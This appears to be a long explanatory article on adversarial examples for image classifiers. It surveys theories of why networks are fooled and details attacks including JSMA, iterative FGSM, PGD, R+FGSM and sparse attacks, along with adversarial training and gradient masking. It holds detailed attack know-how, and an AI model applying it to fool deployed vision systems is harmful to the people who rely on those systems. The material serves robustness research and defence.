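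Mathematicians have proved a version of this second case. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to flip the output of a random two-layer network, where $d$ is the number of inputs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the result to random convolutional networks, the type most used for images. For 150,528 inputs, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is about 0.26%, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor that multiplies it.

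Their proof sketch turns the linear explanation into three statements, each true with high probability: the output is at most a constant $a$ in absolute value, the gradient has a length of at least $C$, and the gradient changes by at most $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. The network is therefore nearly linear within that distance, and following the gradient that far changes the output by at least $\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$. This is more than $a$, so the output changes sign. The formal proof shows that a single step also works. These theorems concern untrained networks with random weights, so they don't explain why training fails to remove the weakness.

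Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of adversarial examples on trained networks in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, trained 192 networks and attacked them with an iterative gradient method. Larger images were consistently easier to attack. On pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of the images fell about tenfold for a classifier built on the image model CLIP and thirtyfold for an adversarially trained EfficientNet.

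So input dimension does seem to matter for deep networks, even though it made no difference to Tanay and Griffin's linear ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. They also found that each class occupies a tiny share of the input space, and that this share shrinks as resolution rises. This violates an assumption used in earlier proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions.

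### Is linearity enough?

A linear classifier does not always have adversarial examples, even when its inputs are high-dimensional. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100 × 100 images with random noise on the left half and a right half that was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. When an image with a black right half was moved along the gradient until its label changed, that half turned grey and then towards white. A person would also have changed the label, so the altered image was not adversarial.

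They propose that vulnerability to adversarial examples depends on the angle of the decision boundary. Natural images occupy a thin region of the input space, and a boundary can separate the classes correctly within that region while lying almost parallel to it, so a short step out of the region crosses the boundary. Training does little to prevent this, because accuracy hardly drops when the boundary tilts along a direction in which the images vary little. In their linear experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt.

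Another objection is that the linear theory struggles to explain why iterative attacks do better than FGSM, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) notes. If the loss were linear inside the box, FGSM would already find the worst point and further steps would gain nothing. The loss must therefore curve within the budget, but this doesn't show that the curvature makes networks vulnerable, since a first linear step often succeeds by itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) raises the stronger objection that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

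### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the data. They argue that images contain patterns, which they call non-robust features, that do predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these features, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

In their main experiment, they changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when they had drawn the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when each original class always received the same wrong label. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%.

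The 43.7% is more telling because whatever a person can see in that training set's images points to the wrong label, so the network must have learned something useful from the perturbations themselves. That result is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations only exploit an accident in one network's weights. It also gives another reason for transfer, since networks trained on similar data will learn similar non-robust features.

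The account doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared each attacked network with four others differing only in their random starting weights. At small budgets, a sizeable share of successful examples barely affected the other four, which suggests they exploited flaws peculiar to one network. Larger budgets mostly produced examples that changed shared features. For examples deliberately made not to transfer, random flips, crops and similar alterations restored the correct label about 86% of the time.

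Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training images. Ordinary training on the filtered images gave 2.0% accuracy under attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, so the filtering evidently left much of the vulnerability in place.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

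There is still no agreed explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, so an attacker can push many overlapping features a little and produce a large error in one of them. This resembles the 2014 argument, applied to internal features instead of pixels.

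In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because they could not control superposition there. They compared FGSM with PGD, a many-step attack, inside a ResNet18. FGSM's single step disturbed the early layers, but by the last stage it raised the number of active features by only 2%, while PGD multiplied it by 2.8.

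Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best perturbation for small linear networks from the overlap between features. PGD's perturbations matched it closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Transfer between networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, so it complements the older accounts. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects superposition to non-robust features, which interfere heavily with other features, so adversarial training removes them and reduces superposition.

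Salvatore and colleagues instead blame the size of the region that a network confidently assigns to each class. For ImageNet-sized inputs, they estimate that this region extends in about 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while natural images of one class vary in only about 20. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. However, the sampling method may partly produce this result. They sample each region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search can stop close to its starting point, so the samples will look high-dimensional because random noise is high-dimensional.

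## JSMA, 2015: changing only a few pixels

In November 2015, Papernot and colleagues published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels as much as possible, whereas FGSM changes every pixel a little. JSMA is a targeted attack meant to keep the L0 norm of the perturbation small. Its designers expected it to be especially useful for inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter than images.

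### The forward derivative

The attack starts from a matrix that Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. This is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, so it has one entry for every pixel $i$ and class $j$:

$$\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each entry gives the rate at which the output for class $j$ rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and ten classes, there are 7,840 entries.

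L-BFGS and FGSM use the gradient of a loss, which has only one number per pixel. That number is a blend of the effects on all the classes. For the cross-entropy loss of a target class $t$, it is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j \ne t} p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} - (1 - p_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}$$

The forward derivative has a separate gradient for each class, so the attacker can choose how to combine them. It also takes more computation, because backpropagation gives the loss gradient in one backward pass but needs one pass per class for the full Jacobian. Papernot and colleagues instead compute the Jacobian forwards from the input, differentiating each layer in terms of the one before.

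*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* illustrates the idea behind JSMA with a tiny network trained to compute the logical AND of two inputs. The input (1, 0.37) gives an output of 0.11, and (1, 0.43) gives 0.95. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes sharply in this region and is small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker can use it to find where a small change will have a large effect.

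### The saliency rule

A saliency map scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Researchers had used such maps to visualise what a network responds to, and JSMA uses them to choose which pixels to change. Let $a_i$ be the effect of pixel $i$ on the target class and $b_i$ its total effect on all the other classes:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

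The score for brightening the pixel is then

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A pixel scores zero if brightening it lowers the target class's output or raises the sum of the other classes' outputs. Otherwise, its score is the product of the sizes of these two effects. A second map, for darkening pixels, reverses the signs.

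The original attack uses the logits for $F$ because softmax makes the derivatives extreme. Using probabilities would also make the rule redundant. They always sum to 1, so $b_i$ would equal $-a_i$ and the score would reduce to $a_i^2$.

With logits, very few pixels meet both conditions. JSMA therefore scores pairs of pixels, adding their two values of $a$ and their two values of $b$ before applying the rule, so that one pixel can compensate for a flaw in the other. The attack then runs as a loop:

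1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of available pixels and pick the best pair.
3. Raise both pixels to 1, the maximum, and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now outputs the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

### One step by hand

In a made-up example, an image has three pixels and a network assigns it to one of three classes. The logits are 3 for class A, 1 for class B and 0 for class C, so the network classifies the image as A, but the attacker wants it classified as B.

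| Pixel | Value | Effect on A | Effect on B (a) | Effect on C | A and C together (b) | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −3 | −0.5 | −1 | −4 | 0 |

Only pixel 1 qualifies alone. Pixel 2 fails because it raises the other classes in sum, and pixel 3 fails because it lowers the target. The pairs score as follows:

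| Pair | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | −3.5 | 8.75 |

The attack picks pixels 2 and 3, neither of which qualified alone, and raises them to 1 by adding 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. If the derivatives stay constant over that distance, the logits become 0.1 for A, 2.1 for B and −0.05 for C, so the attack succeeds. Raising pixel 1 alone would have left A ahead of B by 2.25 to 1.5.

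### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. They took 30,000 MNIST images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Each attack could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, or 112 in practice because JSMA changes them in pairs.

The attack reached its target 97.10% of the time. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of the 784, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

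The success rate depends heavily on the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) ran the original code against a better-trained LeNet. It classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, compared with 98.93% for the 2015 network. JSMA succeeded on 87.34% of attempts against this network and changed 45 pixels on average. Against a second, less accurate network, it succeeded on 96.7%, close to the original result.

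Images of the digits 0, 2 and 8 were hard to push out of their class, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The digits 1 and 7 were very hard to reach as targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This is probably partly because the attack could only add ink, and a 1 has very little.

Papernot and colleagues turned this into a measure of hardness for each pair of source and target digits. They ran the attack with nine limits on how many pixels could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%, plotted the average distortion against the success rate, and took the area under the curve. They also predicted hardness without running the attack, by measuring how much of the first saliency map is zero. The more zeros, the fewer useful changes the attacker can make. Averaged over many images, this measurement roughly reproduced the pattern of hard and easy pairs.

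### Do people notice?

The same paper reports a study of 349 people recruited online to identify digits. They read 95.3% of unaltered images correctly, and about 90% of those in which the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels. Beyond that, the figure dropped to 71%.

Papernot and colleagues asked people which digit they saw, not whether the image looked altered, so their study doesn't establish their conclusion that people cannot perceive the perturbation. White specks on a black background are easy to see, even when the digit remains readable. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack alters far fewer pixels than JSMA, and they still describe its changes as visually noticeable. The specks are also easy for a computer to detect, because the summed squared difference between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the adversarial images than in the originals. However, Papernot and colleagues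 saw no reason to expect this test to work in other settings.

Smaller changes per pixel are less conspicuous, but the attack must then alter more pixels. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, developed an untargeted version that considers every class and can brighten or darken pixels. With full-strength changes on MNIST, it altered 14.9 pixels on average, with an L2 distortion of 3.04. When they used steps of 0.1 and capped the change at 0.5 per pixel, the L2 distortion fell to 1.71 but the number of altered pixels rose to 31.5. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents an attack that controls the size of each pixel's change while limiting how many pixels change.

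The untargeted version improves on the original, but probably by only a few pixels, and the measurements disagree. Wiyatno and colleagues report that the original changed 34.8 pixels on MNIST even with the easiest target, which would mean the new version changes fewer than half as many. However, Carlini and Wagner measured 17 to 20 pixels for the same case, and in a separate test, Wiyatno and Xu measured 17.9 for the original and 14.1 for their version.

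### Classes that don't matter

The saliency rule gives every wrong class equal weight, however unlikely it is. Carlini and Wagner give an example in which brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA rejects that pixel when it is considered alone, although the least likely class has almost no chance of becoming the prediction.

Combey and colleagues corrected this by multiplying each wrong class's derivative by its current probability. These are the same weights that appear in the loss gradient, so the correction restores part of what JSMA had discarded. A second version also multiplies each derivative by the distance the pixel can still move, because a pixel already at 0.95 can gain only 0.05 however steep its derivative. On the better-trained LeNet, the results were:

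| Version | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 |
| Weighted by probability | 96.98% | 38.1 |
| Weighted by probability and room to move | 98.68% | 35.5 |

### The cost of pairs and of never going back

An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, which a computer can score quickly. An ImageNet image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that searching all pairs would take $2^{36}$ (about 69 billion) operations per step. They found that JSMA's success "falls off dramatically" without the pair search, so they recorded it as failing on every ImageNet image.

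That zero means the attack was too slow to run, not that it ran and failed. It also underrates the version of JSMA that uses probabilities. In that version $b_i = -a_i$, so the best pair is always the two pixels with the largest $a_i$, which can be found by sorting the pixels instead of searching over pairs.

JSMA is also greedy. It picks the pair of pixels that looks best at each step and never reverses a choice, even if later changes make an earlier one unnecessary. For random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that it changed 45 pixels on average when using probabilities and 56 when using logits. Their own L0 attack, which starts with every pixel and eliminates the unimportant ones, changed 16.

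*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests how well derivatives, which describe tiny changes, predict the effects of the large changes a sparse attack makes. Partway through an attack, it compares the predicted and actual effects of fully changing one more pixel. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two of the ImageNet networks, changing the pixels predicted to help the attack most made the correct answer slightly more secure on average. JSMA keeps every change it makes without checking its actual effect.

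### Sparse attacks since 2024

Finding the smallest possible set of pixels is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general, and all practical attacks approximate. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth function that has a useful gradient:

$$\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{r_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, while a change of 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack uses gradient descent to minimize this sum plus a loss that is positive until the network misclassifies the image. Gradient descent alone tends to leave tiny changes all over the image, so after each step σ-zero resets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the network misclassifies the image and falls otherwise. A pixel can therefore drop out of the perturbation and return later, which JSMA does not allow.

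On a standard ImageNet network, σ-zero succeeded on all 1,000 test images. It changed a median of 5 colour values and took 1.2 seconds per image, while the closest competitor changed 7 and took 232 seconds. These are untargeted attacks, so the figures aren't comparable with JSMA's 32 pixels. The median may also be slightly low, because images that the network already misclassifies need no changes.

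*AttackBench* (2024) points out that papers introducing an attack tend to test it under conditions that favour it. The benchmark gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero clearly beat all other L0 attacks on the benchmark and came close to the combined best of every attack tested, though Cinà is also the benchmark's lead author.

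σ-zero does less well when the attacker has a fixed number of pixels to spend. For that case, *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced sparse-AutoAttack, which runs two gradient attacks and one random search and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* presents a single attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), that combines the two approaches. GRS starts with a random set of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. The gradient influences which pixels it swaps and sets the new ones to their minimum or maximum values, but GRS keeps a swap only if it actually brings the image closer to an error.

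The paper compares these attacks on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, letting each attack change up to 20 pixels. One of the attacks, GreedyPixel, uses derivatives to rank the pixels, as JSMA does, but it ranks them only once, on the original image, and then changes them one at a time in that order.

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 48–69% |
| σ-zero | 19–37% |
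| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5–14% |
| GRS | 3–12% |

The test is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, which is designed to minimise the number of changed colour values, not to succeed within a budget of whole pixels. Another test shows the advantage of checking each move more clearly. When GRS accepted every swap, its failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks tested.

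Training on sparse adversarial examples makes networks considerably more robust to sparse attacks. Two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way still classified 35% and 58% of the images correctly under GRS with the same 20-pixel limit.

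## Iterative FGSM and PGD, 2016 to 2017: many small steps

FGSM calculates the gradient once and uses it for the whole perturbation budget, even though the gradient can change within that range, whereas JSMA recalculates its derivatives after every pair of pixels it changes. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced FGSM's single step with many small sign steps, recalculating the gradient before each one. They called this the basic iterative method, and many later papers call it iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. In 2017, another group added a random starting point and called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD). It remains one of the most widely used attacks.

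### A small step, then a clip

The attack starts at the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big)$$

The clip function works on each pixel value separately. If a value is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, below 0 or above 255, the function changes it to the nearest allowed value.

Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ on the 0-to-255 scale, so each step moves a pixel value by one brightness level. The number of steps was the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which gives 5 steps at $\varepsilon = 4$, 10 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 20 at $\varepsilon = 16$. This rule of thumb lets a pixel reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare. Each step computes one gradient, so at $\varepsilon = 16$ the attack needs about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

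For example, a pixel with a value of 252 and a budget of 4 can only take values from 248 to 255, because 255 is the maximum brightness. The gradients below are invented.

| Step | Gradient at this pixel | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 253 | 253 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 254 | 254 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 255 | 255 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 256 | 255 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 254 | 254 |

FGSM would have used only the first gradient and left the pixel at 255. By the fifth step, the rest of the image has changed and brightening this pixel no longer raises the loss, so I-FGSM darkens it. A pixel that started at 100 and had a positive gradient at every step would reach 104 after four steps, and clipping would cancel the fifth.

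### Aiming at the least likely class

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many that closely resemble each other, so an untargeted attack may only make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. To get more striking errors, Kurakin and colleagues also aimed the attack at the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, $y_{LL}$. This iterative least-likely-class method lowers the loss for that class:

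$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{LL}))\big)$$

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested the attacks on Inception v3 with all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest perturbation size $\varepsilon$ tested. Accuracy then changed little until $\varepsilon$ passed 32, after which it slowly fell towards zero because the perturbation was making the images unrecognisable to people as well. The iterative attacks made finer changes that left the images recognisable.

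*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same three researchers, gives exact accuracies for an Inception v3 network that classified about 78% of the unaltered images correctly:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| I-FGSM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

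I-FGSM performs surprisingly badly here, no better at small budgets than a single targeted step. The method can probably do better. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, ran the same update with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, which matches the 2016 settings. The attack needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ResNet50, and they report that such attacks often push the accuracy of undefended networks close to zero.

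### Photographing the printouts

In these tests, the attacker can set pixel values directly in a file. A robot or phone app, however, gets its images from a camera, which adds blur, noise and colour changes. Kurakin and colleagues therefore printed original and adversarial images in pairs on an office printer, with QR codes in the corners of each sheet. They photographed the sheets with a handheld phone under normal indoor lighting, taking no steps to help the perturbations survive. They then used the QR codes to straighten and crop the photographs, and classified the results with Inception v3.

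Their measure is the destruction rate. It considers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it:

$$d = \frac{\text{adversarial images classified correctly once photographed}}{\text{all adversarial images}}$$

Each test used 102 images. In one version, the researchers drew the images at random. In the other, they picked images on which the attack had already succeeded digitally, with the network giving its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. The results for $\varepsilon = 16$ were:

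| Attack | Accuracy on files, random images | Accuracy on photographs, random images | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing printed copies of the images reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method was almost perfect on the digital files but the weakest of the three on the photographs, while FGSM lost very little of its effectiveness. Smaller perturbations survived less well, and at $\varepsilon = 2$ even 61.1% of the FGSM examples no longer fooled the model after being photographed. With so few images, the exact rates are uncertain, but the gaps between the attacks are large.

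Kurakin and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtlety of the iterated perturbations. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full budget in a direction that raises the loss over a wide area, while an iterative attack can use a combination of pixel values that works only if it stays intact. The selected images support this explanation. Choosing the most confident errors made the photographs more effective with FGSM but less effective with the iterative attacks, apparently because the iterative attacks' high confidence came from fine adjustments that the camera erased.

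A further test on 1,000 images applied simple digital changes. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative attacks.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues found that examples made with iterative attacks transferred less well to another network than FGSM examples did. They tested examples that fooled one Inception v3 network on a second one, trained from different random starting weights. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM examples, 46% of the I-FGSM examples and 13% of those made with the iterative least-likely-class method. The paper suggests that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network under attack. The momentum attack of 2017 was meant to correct this.

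### Robust to one step, helpless against twenty

The same paper applied adversarial training to ImageNet for the first time. In every batch of 32 training images, the researchers replaced half with adversarial versions, made by one step towards the least likely class. At $\varepsilon = 16$, the accuracies were:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
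| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| I-FGSM | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The trained network was nearly as accurate against the one-step attack as on unaltered images, but training gave it almost no protection against the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues still thought the network would resist attackers without access to its weights, because iterated examples rarely transfer between networks.

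A network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 87.0% of images altered by FGSM but only 76.6% of unaltered images, although an attack should lower accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and they proposed that the network had learned to recognise the resulting pattern and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that ignore the true label. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even with attacks that don't use the true label. It offers another explanation, which is that a short step along the sign of the gradient can lower the loss on a network trained this way.

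### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why one-step training can fail. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss only on the image that FGSM produces. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, or by making the loss curve sharply around each training image, so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, FGSM produces weak examples and the training loss is low, but damaging perturbations still exist within the budget.

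Their measurements on the ImageNet network from the previous experiment fit this explanation. On average, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterated perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's gradient pointed in a poor direction for raising the loss, but it had not vanished. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

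If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker can escape it by stepping away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues called this attack R+FGSM. It first moves every pixel up or down by $\alpha$ at random, then spends the rest of the budget on an ordinary FGSM step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(n), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J(x', y))$$

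Here $n$ is random noise, and the experiments used $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$. The attack still takes only one gradient call. Half the budget goes on a random direction, which ought to make it weaker than FGSM. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used the version that aims at the least likely class, with $\varepsilon = 16/256$, and measured these error rates:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
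|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Adding a random step raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. This attack also caused more errors than the one with two gradient steps, so at the original image a random first step worked better than one along the network's own gradient. In the last row, an attacker who had never seen the trained network and computed the step on Inception v4 caused more errors than one who had the trained network's weights. This contradicted the hope that the network would resist transferred examples.

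A small MNIST network trained on R+FGSM examples classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack. Tramèr and colleagues had more success training on examples made with other, fixed networks, because the network in training cannot weaken an attack computed from another network's gradients. This improved resistance to transferred examples, but white-box iterative attacks still worked about as well as before.

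Researchers later returned to one-step training because it is much faster. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that FGSM training can give real robustness with a random start and a suitable step size, but that it can also fail abruptly, with accuracy under PGD dropping to 0%, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a random start doesn't prevent this failure at larger perturbation budgets. According to that paper, the random start helps by making the whole perturbation shorter on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better, rather than by making the training examples more varied.

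Other defences also mask gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference, all claimed to have white-box robustness but without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on gradients that were hard for an attack to use. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that gradients are suspect if FGSM finds adversarial examples that a multi-step attack misses. However, in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues describe a defence that passes the five usual checks and still depends on masking.

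### PGD and the min-max problem

In June 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as one problem. With $\theta$ for the network's weights and $r$ for the perturbation, it is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\ x + r,\ y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, which chooses the weights that make the worst-case loss small on average. If an attacker could solve the inner problem exactly, a low worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted perturbation does much harm. FGSM solves a linear approximation of the inner problem, and the error in that approximation lets a model with gradient masking appear robust.

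As in FGSM training, each update of the weights treats the perturbations as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the perturbation is the worst one, because the negative gradient with respect to the weights at that point is then also a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smoother loss than most networks have, and an attack finds the maximum only approximately, but in the experiments the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

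This approach depends on whether an attack can get close to the inner maximum. To see how often gradient ascent gets stuck on a poor local peak, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points inside the L-infinity box around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different peaks, which were about as far apart as random points in the box and lay in directions nearly at right angles to each other from the original image. But for each image, the loss at these peaks was almost the same, with no outliers far above the rest.

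From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than PGD, so a network trained to resist PGD should resist all such attacks. The evidence supports this for practical purposes but doesn't prove it, because the restarts all used the same method and, as they say, there may be isolated higher peaks that gradients rarely lead to.

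Their trained networks gave these accuracies under white-box attack:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

The accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network of the same design fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. Unlike the ImageNet network of 2016, the adversarially trained networks did not collapse when the attack took more steps than it had in training. Restarts made a small difference. With 40 steps per run, increasing the number of runs from one to 20 lowered MNIST accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so a single run misses some errors even if the peaks in the loss are similar in height.

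Kurakin and colleagues had also trained on iterated examples without benefit, and suspected that their network was too small. Mądry and colleagues found that network size matters. Small MNIST networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although they were accurate after ordinary training.

The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are fully black or fully white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore removes most of a perturbation of 0.3. With this rounding step and no adversarial training, an ordinary network had an error of at most 11.4% under I-FGSM. Such rounding doesn't work for CIFAR-10, so the 45.8% result on that dataset is better evidence that the training works. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still describes PGD as a direct approach to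 the inner problem.

### How PGD differs from I-FGSM

PGD uses the same update as iterative FGSM. Projection moves a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it, and for an L-infinity box, clipping gives that nearest point. Mądry and colleagues describe multi-step FGSM as essentially PGD.

I-FGSM and PGD differ in their starting point. I-FGSM starts at the original image, while PGD, as Mądry and colleagues used it, starts at a random point within the budget. Because PGD's result can vary between runs, an attacker can restart it and keep the best result, whereas rerunning I-FGSM always gives the same one. Mądry and colleagues also used different step sizes, 0.01 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, but these values are not part of PGD's definition.

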